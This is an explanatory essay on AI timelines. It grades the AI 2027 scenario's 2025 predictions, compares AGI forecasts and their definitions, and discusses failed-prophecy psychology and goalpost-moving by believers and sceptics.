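In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They included numbers so that people could check it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on those numbers in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

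The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation also grew more slowly than predicted, though its annual revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall grade depends on how one combines the results. The grading averaged within categories first, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Todd cites a later update that puts progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace.

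The authors graded their own predictions, but they published the individual grades, so others can dispute them. The predictions without numbers are harder to grade. The authors say most of these were on pace, but one reader pointed out that they had predicted "frequently" updated models without saying how often.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, with an allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. That step is the scenario's most important prediction, and the accuracy of its 2025 revenue forecast is weak evidence that the step will happen as predicted. The year in the title isn't quite the authors' best guess. Lifland says in AXRP's podcast episode *50* (2026) that the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and Todd describes 2027 as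 their single most likely year rather than their median.

Kokotajlo's earlier record is good. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says his 2021 post about the next five years got nearly everything right. His mistakes included predicting a surge in AI propaganda that didn't come and expecting AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years later than it did. But Scott Alexander, whose blog it is, co-wrote *AI 2027* with him.

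### Current forecasts and what they mean by AGI

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) gives the definition used by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast an "automated coder" rather than AGI. Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave his latest estimate in an October interview, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

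| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same survey | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
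| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test and several exams, and assembles a model car | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Mid-2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |

All of these except Hassabis's are medians, meaning the forecaster sees a 50% chance by that date. Much of the spread comes from the definitions. An automated coder only has to write software, while the Metaculus question requires a robot that can work with its hands.

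Definitions can't explain the 56-year gap between the first two rows. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Researchers who give such different answers to similar questions probably don't have a firm date in mind. Only 10% of those invited replied, and people at the leading companies are probably underrepresented.

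The trend across the surveys is more informative than any one date. The forecast year for AI to do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The date has moved earlier rather than receding, and the expected wait has fallen from 45 years to 18. Hassabis's estimate has shortened even faster, to five to ten years as of December 2025. He also admits that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take the technology seriously.

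AI researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists, as well as whether it can ever be built. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October poll that gave 103 AI researchers the same definition of AGI, roughly a system that matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. About 22% said it already existed, 4% said nobody could ever build it, and just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

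### When prophecy fails

Critics who compare the singularity to a cult often expect believers to become more fervent when a predicted date passes. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. When neither came, Martin announced a new message, that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light.

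According to the book, committed members kept their faith after this and began to seek converts, which they had hardly done before. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can reduce the discomfort by finding an excuse for its failure and persuading others to believe the prophecy.

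Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, went through Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the book's central claims were false. The group had been recruiting for months, through press releases, letters to magazines and long talks with visiting teenagers. Riecken had become a spiritual authority whom members called Brother Henry. On the night, he mocked Martin's first excuse and walked out. She wrote the message about the light only after he came back and declared his doubts gone. The group soon broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected aliens to pick her up. Kelly adds that studies of other failed prophecies have mostly found less recruiting afterwards.

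SocraticGadfly's *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes a news report that not everyone thinks Kelly's arguments overturn the whole theory, which also rests on laboratory experiments. Kelly's own evidence is also consistent with part of the original story, since Martin and her two closest followers dropped the prophecy but went on believing in aliens and psychic messages. A believer in the singularity could likewise give up a predicted date and keep the outlook that produced it.

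### Postponed dates and moved goalposts

A change in a forecast's date is easy to check if the definition of the predicted event stays the same. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, they kept their definition of it and listed their reasons, including METR's newer time-horizon estimates.

A change of definition is harder to spot. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet, and believers often accuse sceptics of defining it this way. Sometimes the change is reasonable. Hofstadter thought that unbeatable chess required general intelligence, but Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, so it was sensible to conclude that chess is a worse test of intelligence than he had thought. But if a sceptic draws the same conclusion about every test a machine passes, no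 result can prove the sceptic wrong.

A skeptic moves the goalposts by naming a new standard only after a machine has met the old one. Landgrebe and Smith had rejected Turing's test as a criterion for AGI before any LLM passed it, so they didn't move the goalposts on that test, though their forecast about dialogue still failed. Hofstadter didn't move his either; he said in a 2023 interview that recent AI had shaken some of his deepest beliefs.

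Believers can make their predictions easier to fulfill by weakening the definition of AGI, as Huang did when he counted an agent that makes one briefly popular app. They can also leave AGI undefined, as the *State of AI Report 2026*, from the investor Nathan Benaich, does when it predicts "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the same report grades its old predictions strictly, and counted only two of last year's ten as fully correct. Hassabis, on the other hand, has proposed a test that hardly any person would pass. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he would train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

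Several predictions come due soon. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make the definition more precise before estimating the probability, which it put at about 6%. The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* says that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year. Anthropic already says that Claude leads a quarter of its AI research, so both sides could claim to be right unless someone defines "meaningfully" first.
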